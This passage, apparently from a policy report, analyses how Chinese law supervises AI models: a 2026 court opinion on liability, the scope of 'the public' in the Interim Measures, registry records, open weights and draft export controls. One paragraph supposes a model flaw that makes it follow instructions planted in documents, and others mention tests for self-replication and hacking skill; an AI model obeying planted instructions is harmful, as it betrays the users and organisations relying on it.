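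The penalties are also a weak point. Under the Law on the Progress of Science and Technology, authorities can order an organisation to correct unethical research, and can take back public money and bar those responsible from publicly funded projects. These penalties are serious for a university, but less so for a company that pays for its own training runs, unless another law allows a fine. Outlook counts the AI ethics measures among departmental rules, but the ministries seem to have issued them by notice, which is more usual for documents of lower rank. Such documents cannot create new administrative penalties.

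### What the courts add after harm

Judges have to decide disputes about AI whether or not a ministry has written rules for it. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), a 24-article opinion on how courts should handle these disputes, which took effect the same day. The opinion applies existing statutes and does not require anyone to test, file or register a model, and it ranks below a formal judicial interpretation.

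Unless a statute provides for stricter liability, a victim must show that the defendant was at fault. Judges should consider the setting, how autonomous and transparent the system was, the possible harm, and what the developer or provider could have done to prevent it. This gives companies a reason to test their models even where no regulator requires it, since a developer that ignored a well-known danger will find it harder to deny fault. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University said in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that companies without fault would not be liable, so liability would not stifle innovation.

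For generated content, the opinion borrows from the law on internet platforms. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, that person can notify the provider with initial evidence. The provider becomes liable if it does not act in time. A user who deliberately provokes the false statement is also liable. Jiang Peishan (2026) reports in the People's Court Daily that the court's judicial committee took the view in discussion that judges may also hold a provider liable without notice if it ignored an obvious infringement.

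Product defects bring the stricter kind of liability, and the opinion confirms that this applies to cars. When a defect in an assisted-driving system and a driver's carelessness both contribute to an accident, the opinion allows the victim to sue the driver and the manufacturer or seller together. If the loss is 1 million yuan and the court finds the manufacturer 30% responsible, the manufacturer owes 300,000 yuan and the driver 700,000. If the court cannot tell how much each contributed, they owe 500,000 each. The opinion does not set a similar rule for fully automated cars.

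The rules on evidence may matter just as much. A court can require a carmaker to hand over complete driving records if the court needs them to establish the cause of a crash. Cheng Zijiao (2026), a commentator at the Beijing News, notes that if a company withholds evidence without good reason, the court may accept the other side's account of what it would show. Victims seldom have the data, so without such a rule a right to sue could be of little use to them.

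Drivers who rely too much on the technology can still face criminal punishment. Yicai reports that in September 2025 a man surnamed Wang got drunk, fitted a device that defeated his car's monitoring system, and slept in the passenger seat for 20 minutes while the car drove. A court considered him still the driver, sentenced him to a month and a half in detention, and fined him 4,000 yuan.

Lawsuits offer much less protection against the dangers of an unreleased frontier model. Someone has to suffer harm, find out what caused it and identify a defendant who can pay. Under the Product Quality Law, a producer escapes product liability if it proves it never put the product into circulation. That defence would often cover an internal model, and the victim would then have to prove fault. If a model helped cause a catastrophe, compensation would come too late for many victims and could easily exceed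 the developer's assets.

Open-weight developers may have further protection. The People's Court Daily's overview (2026) reports that judges may find a developer not liable if it provides code modules free as open source and has publicly explained their functions and safety risks. The provision is in the opinion's section on intellectual property and refers to code, so it is unclear whether courts would extend it to model weights or to physical injuries.

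### A model that belongs to no field yet

The same language model can summarise medical records, assess loan applications, write code and control a robot, but it may be doing none of these on the day training ends. At that point the drug regulator has no device to examine, the financial regulator has no bank to inspect, and the industry ministry has no car to approve. Each body's authority begins when somebody uses the model in the field that body regulates.

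Leaving supervision to other ministries and the courts is tolerable for harms that come from the use itself. A hospital, for example, can reject a model that reads scans badly. The approach is much less satisfactory for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because a person can ask for that help through almost any product. Cyberattacks also don't belong to an industry that a ministry licenses. The police can pursue the attacker, and health officials can inspect a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, but neither power requires anyone to test the model beforehand.

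Sector regulators can also duplicate each other's work without finding the common cause of a fault. Suppose a model has a flaw that makes it follow instructions planted in documents. A bank may notice a suspicious transfer, a hospital may find an altered record, and a factory may have a machine stop without explanation. Each reports to a different authority, if it reports at all. The bank's supervisor can make the bank stop using the model, but the bank may have no access to the model's training data, and the developer may be in a different province and outside the sector that the supervisor regulates.

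The Supreme People's Court's opinion does at least distinguish between general-purpose and specialised models. It asks judges to consider how far each kind can spread risk and how much control its developer has, and to divide liability accordingly. Cheng reports that Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, applied a similar idea to copyright at the press conference, saying that liability should match a party's ability to control the outcome. The same principle would suit supervision before release, since only the developer can examine and change a closed model before anyone else uses it, but someone would have to be assigned to check that the developer had done so.

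Dai Xin, the other scholar in the Legal Daily interview, wants legislation to specify who decides which questions about AI and by what procedure. Such legislation could choose a lead body for models that do not yet have a use, without creating a single AI authority as some proposals would. The industry ministry is an obvious candidate because it leads on ethics review and already approves complex products, but it is also responsible for helping the companies it would have to restrain.

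## When a service sold to businesses counts as a service to the public

The Interim Measures apply to services for "the public" (*gongzhong*) but do not define the term. Much Chinese AI is sold to businesses, which either offer it to people outside the company or use it only internally. A developer that sells only to companies may therefore need both a security assessment and a filing, or neither, depending on how officials interpret the term.

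### From the developer to the user

Suppose a travel app answers questions about visas. A traveller types a question, and the app's owner passes it through an API to a cloud platform. The platform runs a model that another company developed, and the answer returns by the same route.

The app's owner is the easiest to classify, because it offers generated content to anyone who downloads the app. Xie and Zhao, lawyers at Han Kun, write that a company can become a provider by calling someone else's model through an API or by putting its own interface on an existing product.

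The developer is harder to classify. The Interim Measures define providers to include those who supply a service through an API, and the regulator repeated that wording when it answered journalists' questions in July 2023. *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (Luo, Dan and Ponder, 2023) concludes that the Measures could cover both the developer and the company that deals with consumers, as long as the public in China uses the technology. The same reasoning would cover a cloud platform that sells access to the model under its own name, but probably not one that only rents out computers.

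Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. When a service has several providers, one company may not be able to do all of this. The app's owner can block the traveller's account but cannot retrain the model, while the developer can retrain it but may not know who the traveller is. Covington's practitioner's guide (2023) notes that the Measures do not specify how different kinds of provider should divide these duties. Companies therefore have to settle this in their contracts, and PwC's *China Compass, Summer 2024* (2024) warns that partners who leave the division unclear will react too slowly when something goes wrong.

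### Three readings of "the public"

The broad reading counts every customer outside the supplier's organisation as part of the public. The API clause supports this, and so does Article 22, which defines users as organisations as well as individuals. Few lawyers defend the broad reading in full. Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know About China's New Generative AI Measures* comes closest. It suggests that the Measures may apply to companies that only provide access through an API, but it leaves the meaning of "public" open.

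The main objection to the broad reading is that it makes the word "public" almost redundant. Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* noted, when the Measures were still a draft, that existing Chinese rules did not usually consider who a service was intended for. The rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis have no condition of this kind. The drafters presumably limited the Measures to services offered to the public because they meant to exclude some customers.

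On the narrow reading, the Measures cover only services open to consumers in general. China Briefing's *How to Interpret China's First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* (2023) takes this view and predicts more opportunities for "enterprise-facing applications". PwC similarly writes that a service limited to certain people falls outside the Measures. The expert opinion on the regulator's WeChat account, which endorsed the "vertical supply" of AI among companies and institutions, supports this reading.

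Critics of the narrow reading can point to the API clause, since consumers rarely use an API directly. Supporters could reply that the clause is about APIs that anyone can sign up for. A more serious problem with the narrow reading is that a developer could avoid the Measures by selling through a separate company. That company would be the provider, but it could tell inspectors little about how the developer trained the model.

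Under the third reading, a sale to a business counts if the customer uses the model to serve the public. Xie and Zhao write that sales to businesses are not automatically excluded. If a business customer puts the model into a customer service product that anyone can use, they think officials are fairly likely to treat the supplier as serving the public. In September 2025, their colleague Li Jun similarly advised companies with business clients to consider who the audience is, how they supply the service and how far its output may spread.

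End use is a sensible test, but it makes the developer's duties depend on someone else's decisions. A factory might buy API access to draft repair manuals, then later use it to run a help page for its own customers. The developer would become a provider without changing anything. It could forbid such uses in the contract, but it would still have to detect breaches.

This test also does not settle how large or open a group must be to count as the public. Xie and Zhao warn that even a trial version may count as a public service once it has enough users, but neither they nor the Measures give a number.

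### Duties that apply to business suppliers anyway

Some suppliers have duties whichever reading is correct. The deep synthesis rule covers "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service, and Article 19 requires them to file their algorithms just as the service's provider must. An April 2026 overview by Xie and two other Han Kun lawyers still lists this duty and applies the public-opinion threshold to supporters as well as providers. The developer behind the travel app would therefore have to file its algorithm even if it were not a provider under the Interim Measures.

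The filing system provides for companies that supply technology to other businesses. According to the Guangzhou guide, an applicant describes either the product that uses its algorithm or how it supplies the technology as a service. A technical supporter that has filed must display its filing number on its website or app. The regulator's first list of deep synthesis filings, from June 2023, gave each company's role. It listed an Alibaba research unit as a technical supporter, with an algorithm that served business customers through an API.

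This algorithm filing does not replace the large-model filing. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls the combination "dual filing". A technical supporter that is not a provider under the Interim Measures would need only the algorithm filing. Technical supporters must also arrange a security assessment for face and voice tools, and for tools that generate objects or scenes that may affect national security or the national image.

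The pressure to build public services on filed models affects developers more. The Interim Measures do not require developers to use filed models, and Article 7 requires only that foundation models come from lawful sources. In its 2024 requirements, TC260 told providers that build on another company's foundation model to use a filed one, but that document is not binding.

The requirement matters in practice because of the registration procedure. A service can register only if it directly calls a filed model. Otherwise its owner must complete the full filing, which requires detailed evidence about training data that usually only the developer has. Li adds that there is no mature route for filing a foreign model whose workings the applicant cannot see. A developer that wants to sell to consumer apps in China therefore has a strong reason to file its model, even on the narrow reading.

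Changing the model can also rule out registration. Sabio (2026), in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, says a company will probably need the full filing if it fine-tunes a model or runs an open-source one itself for public use. A company that lets an unchanged model look things up in the company's own documents may still qualify for registration, but he advises asking the local cyberspace office first. Sabio's firm sells help with these procedures, so it has an interest in making them sound difficult, but his main distinction matches the official description of registration.

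### Models installed on a customer's own servers

Banks, hospitals and government offices often want to run a model on their own machines to keep their data on site. They can pay a developer to install a copy, or buy an "all-in-one machine", a server with the model already installed. They can also download an open-weight model themselves, in which case there may be no seller.

In early 2025, many local governments and universities installed DeepSeek's models or connected to them. In *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, the lawyers 李 and 徐 give the example of Zhejiang University, which built an assistant on a locally installed copy. Their advice on filing starts from the public-opinion threshold. An installed copy can need a filing if the public can use it, while a cloud model for staff may not, because where the model runs does not decide the matter.

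The seller of an installed copy is difficult to treat as the provider because, once the copy is running, the seller may not see any questions or answers, so it cannot suspend a user or report illegal content. The customer can do both. If a bank later opens its copy to account holders, the bank becomes the provider. It would then have to ask the regulator's local office whether it could register, because it used a filed model unchanged, or needed the full filing, because it ran the model itself.

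Bird & Bird's *China TMT* update for late 2025 reports work on security standards for all-in-one machines. These standards could set requirements for the machines themselves, whether or not the buyer serves the public.

### One model, four sales

Suppose a developer in Chengdu has a language model but no chatbot of its own, and it sells to four businesses. A recipe app company buys API access to serve the app's users, and a factory buys API access for an internal tool that drafts maintenance notes. A bank buys a copy of the model to run on its own servers for its staff. A construction company buys an online tool that gives safety instructions to 300 outside electricians.

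The table shows the developer's duties under the Interim Measures.

| Sale | Broad reading | Narrow reading | End-use reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| API behind the recipe app | Provider; needs a security assessment and filing | Not a provider, but the app needs a filed model to register | Provider; needs a security assessment and filing |
| API for the factory's tool | Provider; probably no filing | No duties | No duties while the tool stays internal |
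| Copy on the bank's servers | Provider if selling a copy counts as a service; probably no filing | No duties | No duties while only staff use it |
| Tool for the electricians | Provider; probably no filing | No duties | Probably no duties |

The recipe app's owner is a provider on all three readings and would normally register. The factory and the bank are exempt because they use the model only for their own work. The construction company's status is less certain because the electricians are not its employees. On the broad reading, it would be providing a service to the public. On the end-use reading, the 300 electricians would probably count as a closed group because the company chose them. A delivery platform that gave a similar tool to a million couriers who had signed up through an app would have a much weaker case for exemption.

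The broad reading would not by itself require the developer to file, because filing also depends on the public-opinion threshold. Xie and Zhao think officials interpret the threshold broadly, but their examples are services that reach an open audience, directly or indirectly, and services that let people post or comment. A tool for writing maintenance notes does neither. Under the broad reading, the developer would still have the ordinary duties, such as using lawful training data and handling complaints, and inspectors could ask how it trained the model.

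The deep synthesis rule would also require an algorithm filing for the recipe app sale, because the developer supports a public service above the threshold. The factory's API and the electricians' tool may also fall under the rule because the developer supplies them online, but they are probably below the threshold. The bank's copy probably falls outside the rule because it runs on a closed network.

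### What officials and companies do in practice

The dispute matters more as businesses buy more AI, which the central government is encouraging. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus", aims for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It encourages companies to sell "Model as a Service" and "Agent as a Service". It also promises to improve security assessment and filing, but does not say whether sales to businesses should require either.

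Business use is already large. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that the city's main AI companies had served more than 30,000 institutions across the country and their models handled 746 million calls a day. Those calls presumably include many from consumer products, so the figure does not measure closed business use.

A Beijing subsidy gives businesses a financial reason to choose a filed model even for entirely internal tools, for which the Interim Measures do not require one. Under a 2026 guide to "model vouchers" from Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area, an organisation can recover up to half the cost of using a model, to a maximum of 5 million yuan. The vouchers cover API calls, cloud services, private installation and the software in all-in-one machines, but only if the national regulator has filed the model. Shanghai's 2026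 subsidy notice also offers money for API calls and private installation.

Xie and Zhao predicted in 2023 that customers in finance, telecommunications and health care would start to demand that their suppliers file. Some companies do advertise the filing status of their business products. For example, the user notice for QAX-GPT, a paid tool that helps security teams analyse cyberattacks, has the heading "model filing". But the company may have been responding to customers' demands or being cautious, so the heading does not prove that the law required a filing.

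Official guidance does not settle whether a service sold to businesses counts as a service to the public. The Guangzhou guide does not discuss sales from one company to another. Sabio says closed business services need to be assessed case by case, partly because local offices may interpret "the public" differently.

Sabio's examples of registrations from May and June 2026 include a fund manager's financial assistant, Didi's automated customer service, a hospital's health service and Beijing's citizen hotline. In each case, the organisation that deals with the public registered the application, even if another company had built the model. Many businesses evidently accept that offering a purchased model to their own customers makes them providers.

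Enforcement also concentrates on products the public can reach. The regulator's July 2026 statement listed failure to file or register first among the problems its campaign had targeted, and reported that Huawei's app store had added a special check of AI services' filings. Software that a developer installs at a power company avoids that check because it does not go through an app store. The statement did not name any supplier that officials had punished for selling an unfiled model only for internal use.

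This evidence favours the end-use reading. The narrow reading can explain why the fund manager and the hospital registered, but it less easily explains why the definition of a provider includes companies that supply an API. The broad reading explains the API clause but makes the word "public" nearly redundant, and there is no clear case of officials applying it to a closed business sale. The lack of such a case is fairly weak evidence, since the regulator has little opportunity to notice these sales.

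The choice between the readings matters most for specialist developers whose customers use their models only internally. A developer that sells an unfiled model to grid operators for their engineers to use probably has no filing duty under the Interim Measures, however serious the consequences of a mistake. Large developers are least affected, since most have public chatbots or sell to companies that do, and so have to file anyway.

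## Whether China's frontier models escape supervision in practice

Most of China's leading AI developers run a public chatbot, so most have filed something with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Whether the regulator's critics or its defenders are right therefore depends largely on how much of a developer's later work that first filing covers. The public registry is the broadest source of evidence on this.

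### What 6,000 registry records contain

Qian analysed two of the regulator's lists, updated to November 2025. The first covers generative AI services, including models that a company trained or fine-tuned and applications that use someone else's model unchanged. The second covers algorithms filed under the deep synthesis rule, and each record describes a specific function, such as generating video or virtual presenters. Qian used the second list mainly to study what the big developers were building, and left out a third list that mostly covers recommendation algorithms.

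The lists had more than 6,000 records in total, but most are presumably algorithm filings rather than generative AI models, since China had only 1,183 generative AI filings and registrations at the end of 2025. One company can have many algorithm filings. Qian also warns that the data are not perfectly clean and may miss some entries.

Private companies dominated the list of generative AI services, with state bodies a distant second. Among state-owned companies, Inspur had seven models, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Public hospitals had launched five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks seven customer service assistants. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang accounted for more than 80% of all models and applications.

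The registry seems to capture new public products fairly well. New applications in the registry surged about three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and new models surged about six months after the release. These delays are roughly what one would expect if companies hurried to build products and then waited for the regulator.

The public registry captures new versions badly. Qian names ten models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released in 2025, but the registry has just one entry for each company's model family: DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The deep synthesis filing was also supposed to track updates, but only a few developers ever refiled, in 2022 and 2023. A company may have privately sent officials documents about a new version that has no entry, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials saw it.

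The registry omits custom products for a single business client, as well as internal, non-public and overseas work. Qian infers that business sales make up more of the market than the records suggest. Nobody can calculate how much more from the registry, because it does not count the systems that companies never had to file.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and R1, which it built on V3, less than four weeks later, on 20 January 2025. It published the weights of both models immediately, so people abroad could download them as soon as people in China could use them. A review usually takes at least two months, so a separate review of R1 would have had to start before V3 was public. That is possible, but the single entry suggests that DeepSeek released R1 under an existing filing.

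DeepSeek has since become partly state-owned and intends to keep publishing weights, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. A state shareholder might hear about a powerful model well before its release. But the account does not identify the shareholder, and a shareholder has no particular reason to test a model for dangerous abilities.

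Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before the conference and K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as "3T-class", which presumably means about three trillion parameters. Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were put on Hugging Face, an American model-sharing platform, so that others could run the model independently. A full review would have taken most of the 14 weeks between K3 and K3.1 Pro, and the registry does not show whether one took place.

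Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%. Unless Moonshot only estimated the 90.5% score, it is unusually concrete evidence that the company had an unreleased version that was better at hacking. The Interim Measures did not require Moonshot to show that version to anyone.

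Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing its weights. Foreign customers cannot download it, though they may be able to use it online. It is unclear whether the model was reviewed separately, because the regulator's most recent list ends on 31 October and would not include a filing accepted in the two weeks before the launch. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that Alibaba's more closed approach to some models was a business decision, and that the government had not pressed them to withhold weights.

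Officials know something about models that companies have not released. They discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) whether to restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) adds that the meetings covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The Ministry of Commerce led the discussions and the state planning agency took part, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

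These talks are some evidence that the state can reach unreleased models informally. But they were reportedly about who abroad should have access to the models, and officials can discuss that without anyone testing what the models can do.

### When a developer publishes weights

The Interim Measures do not mention weights. Weights produce nothing until someone runs the model. On the most natural reading, a developer that only publishes weights is therefore not providing a service and does not have to file.

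The best counterargument relies on a weak comparison between publishing weights and supplying generation through an API, which the definition of a provider covers. Both give others the means to generate text, so if doing this for an app company counts as a service, doing it for everyone might count too. But the owner of an API runs the model and answers every request, while the publisher of weights may never learn who downloaded them.

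The deep synthesis rule's category of technical supporters might fit better. If a public app runs on downloaded weights, their developer has arguably supplied the app's technology, but it would be odd to expect the developer to file because of a customer it cannot identify.

DeepSeek and Moonshot have not had to settle this question because they also run chatbots. It would matter more for a laboratory that published a strong model but offered no service.

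Other people who use the model have their own duties. The table covers the case where Moonshot has a valid filing for the model and the public services are above the public-opinion threshold.

| Use of the model | Duty under the Interim Measures |
|---|---|
| A tutoring app calls the model through Moonshot's API | Registration |
| The app's owner runs an unchanged copy on its own servers | Registration or full filing, depending on local practice |
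| The owner fine-tunes the copy and offers it to the public | Full filing |
| A bank runs a copy for its own staff | None |
| A company in Jakarta runs a copy for Indonesian customers | None |
| A hobbyist runs a copy at home | None |

Experts differ on the second row. Sabio expects a full filing, but Qian groups unmodified, locally installed models with applications that call an API, which suggests lighter treatment.

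A very large open model is somewhat easier to supervise after publication than a small one, which can run on an ordinary laptop. If K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters and each takes up half a byte, the weights alone fill 1.5 terabytes. Few hobbyists have that much fast memory, so most copies will probably run in data centres, and Chinese officials can at least find the ones in China.

If officials found a serious fault in Kimi, they could order Moonshot to suspend its own service and correct the model, and tell Chinese platforms to remove products built on it. They could not recall copies already on servers outside China, and people running those copies would get the correction only if they downloaded the new version.

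Removing dangerous material before training, as Moonshot did, should last longer than teaching a model to refuse, because a user has to supply the missing knowledge. It was only a partial remedy here, since K3.1 Pro still passed 81% of the hacking test. To prevent that, an official would have had to step in before 4 November.

### Models trained or offered abroad

Chinese developers still do much of their frontier training outside China. Graylin and colleagues report that these developers rely largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, accessed through offshore partners, and mention an allegation that Moonshot used such chips in Southeast Asia. Zhipu, by contrast, trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei hardware.

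A developer that trains its model abroad must still file if it serves users in mainland China, because the Interim Measures apply based on where the users are. But training abroad weakens one of the regulator's other means of supervising an unreleased model, since the Cybersecurity Law's duties for network operators cover networks in mainland China. Inspectors cannot enter a data centre in another country, though they can still summon the company's managers in Beijing or Hangzhou.

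The Interim Measures do not cover services offered only abroad. The developer MiniMax, for instance, has a companion app, Talkie, for users abroad and a separate one, Xingye, for the mainland. Only Xingye has to go through the regulator's procedures. Graylin and colleagues found that a rising share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad, so this gap is likely to grow.

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of China's list of controlled technology exports that would cover some of these models. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 additions concern AI. The draft would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, and the export of AI agents that serve national defence, core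 government work or critical information infrastructure.

Unlike the Interim Measures, the draft defines its scope by technology, whether or not that technology is offered as a service to the public. According to AsiaOne, the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. Such misuse is much closer to what worries the regulator's critics than anything in the filing test.

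However, the draft applies only when technology leaves the country. It also exempts access through APIs, websites, apps and online software. A company could therefore use a controlled model internally in Beijing and sell access to it worldwide, but would need permission to install it on a customer's server in Singapore.

The draft also covers publishing weights, though lightly. ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) says that open-source releases would get automatic licences. Technology that is already public, through earlier releases or academic papers, would be outside the controls. Under automatic licensing, the ministry would know that a release was coming, but officials would presumably have little scope to refuse it.

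Exporters had to register certain transfers from 16 October, before the rules were final; the ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing their models openly and licensing them abroad. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes this as state approval. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account's assurance that AI companies could keep selling "as usual".

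"Approval" may be too strong a word. If the process began with the draft, it took at most six days, which is long enough to check documents but hardly long enough to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The announcement named only two companies. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 13 days later, and it is unclear whether Moonshot had also registered.

### Official testing before release

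The export process is the closest thing in 2026 to a new official review of frontier models before release. In Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo describes a network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies that divide the work of evaluating models. He considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable, because it trains large models itself and runs OpenCompass, a system covering hundreds of tests.

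Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to companies' models before release, or that its results automatically affect the regulator's decisions. The laboratory also develops models that compete with those it might evaluate, so companies would have good reason to hesitate before giving it an unreleased model.

Support for earlier testing is growing in semi-official circles. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from the organisation that runs the annual internet summit in Wuzhen, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down. The listed contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent,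 but not from DeepSeek or Moonshot. The report is not binding and describes its conclusions as scholarly.

### What developers do unprompted

Chinese developers have made some safety promises that go beyond the filing test. In December 2024, seventeen companies signed commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance, which include "alignment checks" to examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Zhang and colleagues report that five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. It calls for better assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", a phrase that could cover biological weapons or hacking but doesn't specify either.

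The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a much more specific template policy for developers. It sets "yellow lines", at which a developer should add safeguards and oversight, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk and can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line concerns models that make it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. Developers would forecast a model's abilities before training it and test it before deployment. A company that adopted the policy would therefore have to consider the dangers of its internal models too, but adoption is voluntary.

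DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and skill in cyberattacks. It has not published the results, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the tests were or whether DeepSeek changed anything because of them. Moonshot disclosed more, describing what it removed from K3.1 Pro's training data and how much the model's hacking score fell.

These efforts do not seem typical. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote the conference account's section on laboratories, found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several people told him that American chip restrictions leave laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. That may be true, but Chinese companies have an interest in saying so because they want the restrictions lifted.

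Little is publicly known about the safety teams inside DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. If developers mainly see safety as compliance, most safety staff are probably preparing content tests and filing documents. Outsiders can't easily judge whether anyone on these teams could delay a launch because of a model's hacking abilities.

### What outsiders can check

Independent researchers can learn most about models with public weights, which are also the models officials can control least. Anyone with enough hardware can run a hacking test on K3.1 Pro and compare the result with Moonshot's 81%. They cannot check the 90.5% result, because Moonshot did not release that version. Researchers can query Qwen4-Max through an online service, but Alibaba can change the model or block their accounts.

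*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes widespread adoption of Chinese open-weight models around the world and urges policymakers to study how people deploy them. A model's capabilities do not reveal who uses it, and China's registry cannot provide that information for copies abroad or inside companies.

The regulator publishes the names of accepted services but not their test results. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders depend on leaks and on what the company chooses to disclose about it.

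### Findings by category

In the table, "supervised" means that a binding rule brings the system before the regulator and that there is evidence that organisations comply. A system can count as supervised without anyone testing it for catastrophic risks.

| Category | Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public launch in mainland China | Supervised | DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen all have registry entries |
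| New version of a filed model | Partly supervised | Ten models from 2025 share three entries, and providers can assess updates themselves |
| Weights only | Partly supervised | Companies that host a model for the mainland public must file or register, but the publisher probably need not |
| Internal only | Unsupervised | The Interim Measures exempt internal use, and there is no known case of the regulator testing such a model |
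| Abroad only, as an online service | Unsupervised | The Interim Measures do not apply, and the draft export controls exempt online access |
| Abroad only, installed on foreign servers | Partly supervised | The commerce ministry has required registration of certain transfers since October 2026, and licensing rules are in draft |
| State body serving the public | Supervised | The registry includes public hospitals, state-controlled banks and government offices |
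| State body's internal system | Unsupervised | The regulator has issued guidance but requires no filing |
| Military | Unknown | The registry excludes military research, and the armed forces make their own rules |

The finding on internal models is the most open to challenge. The ethics review measures of April 2026 apply to some internal projects. AI Safety in China reports that the draft required committees only "where conditions permit", and that the final text dropped this phrase. But standards bodies were still working out how to conduct reviews. Officials may also learn a good deal about unreleased models in private, as the talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai suggest. If they used that knowledge to make a company test or hold back a model, "partly supervised" would be more accurate, but no such case is public.

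## How a national AI law would move the boundary

The Interim Measures are only a departmental rule, so an AI law passed by the national legislature could override their exemption for research and internal use. Unreleased models could then come under supervision even if the Cyberspace Administration of China never changed its own rules. As of early November 2026, China had neither passed such a law nor published a bill. The best guides to what a law might contain are the government's statements, three drafts by legal scholars, and many drafts from provinces and cities.

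### From a promised law to "comprehensive legislation"

Officials normally begin work on a Chinese law by studying whether the country needs it and what it should cover. A ministry or legislative committee then drafts a text and circulates it inside the government. After that, the bill goes to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which usually publishes it for comment after the first reading.

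According to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), the State Council quietly promised an AI law in mid-2023. Its 2023 and 2024 work plans both listed an AI bill as in preparation. The 2025 plan dropped the bill and mentioned only legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. Meanwhile, ministries kept issuing separate rules on subjects such as labelling and companion apps.

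On 11 May 2026 the State Council and the Standing Committee published their legislative plans for the year. The State Council now wanted to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI, but in China IP Law Update's translation, *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), this goal appears only in the preface. The plan lists 14 bills for submission, each with the body drafting it, and 28 more in preparation, and none of them is an AI law. One of the 14 is the police ministry's draft amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law, which had its first reading in August.

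The Standing Committee's plan is no firmer. As quoted in the Legal Daily, it calls for "relevant parties", which it doesn't name, to press ahead with research and drafting on AI, with review to follow as circumstances allow.

Officials have continued to discuss an AI law since then. The technology site IT Home reported a press conference on 31 July under a headline about speeding up work on the "AI Law", but the remarks it quoted from Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, were about monitoring risks, early warning and emergency response. The commission was clearer on 3 November, when, according to Caixin, its official Wang Ruomeng promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with separate laws on data, computing power, algorithms and major uses. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI.

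The word "basic" suggests a statute on which other rules would rest, which goes further than the 2025 plan did. The promise about the life cycle would in principle cover a model in training, but officials could keep it by issuing recommended standards, which would give developers no new duty.

The law is therefore somewhere between research and drafting. The Personal Information Protection Law took ten months from first reading in October 2020 to adoption. At that pace, an AI bill that reached the Standing Committee in early 2027 would become law around the end of that year.

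### Three drafts by scholars

None of the three expert drafts has official standing. They may still matter, because Chinese bills sometimes draw directly on scholars' proposals, but such proposals can also have little or no effect. DigiChina recounts that a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted a personal information law in 2005 at a government office's request. Work then stalled for years, and little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

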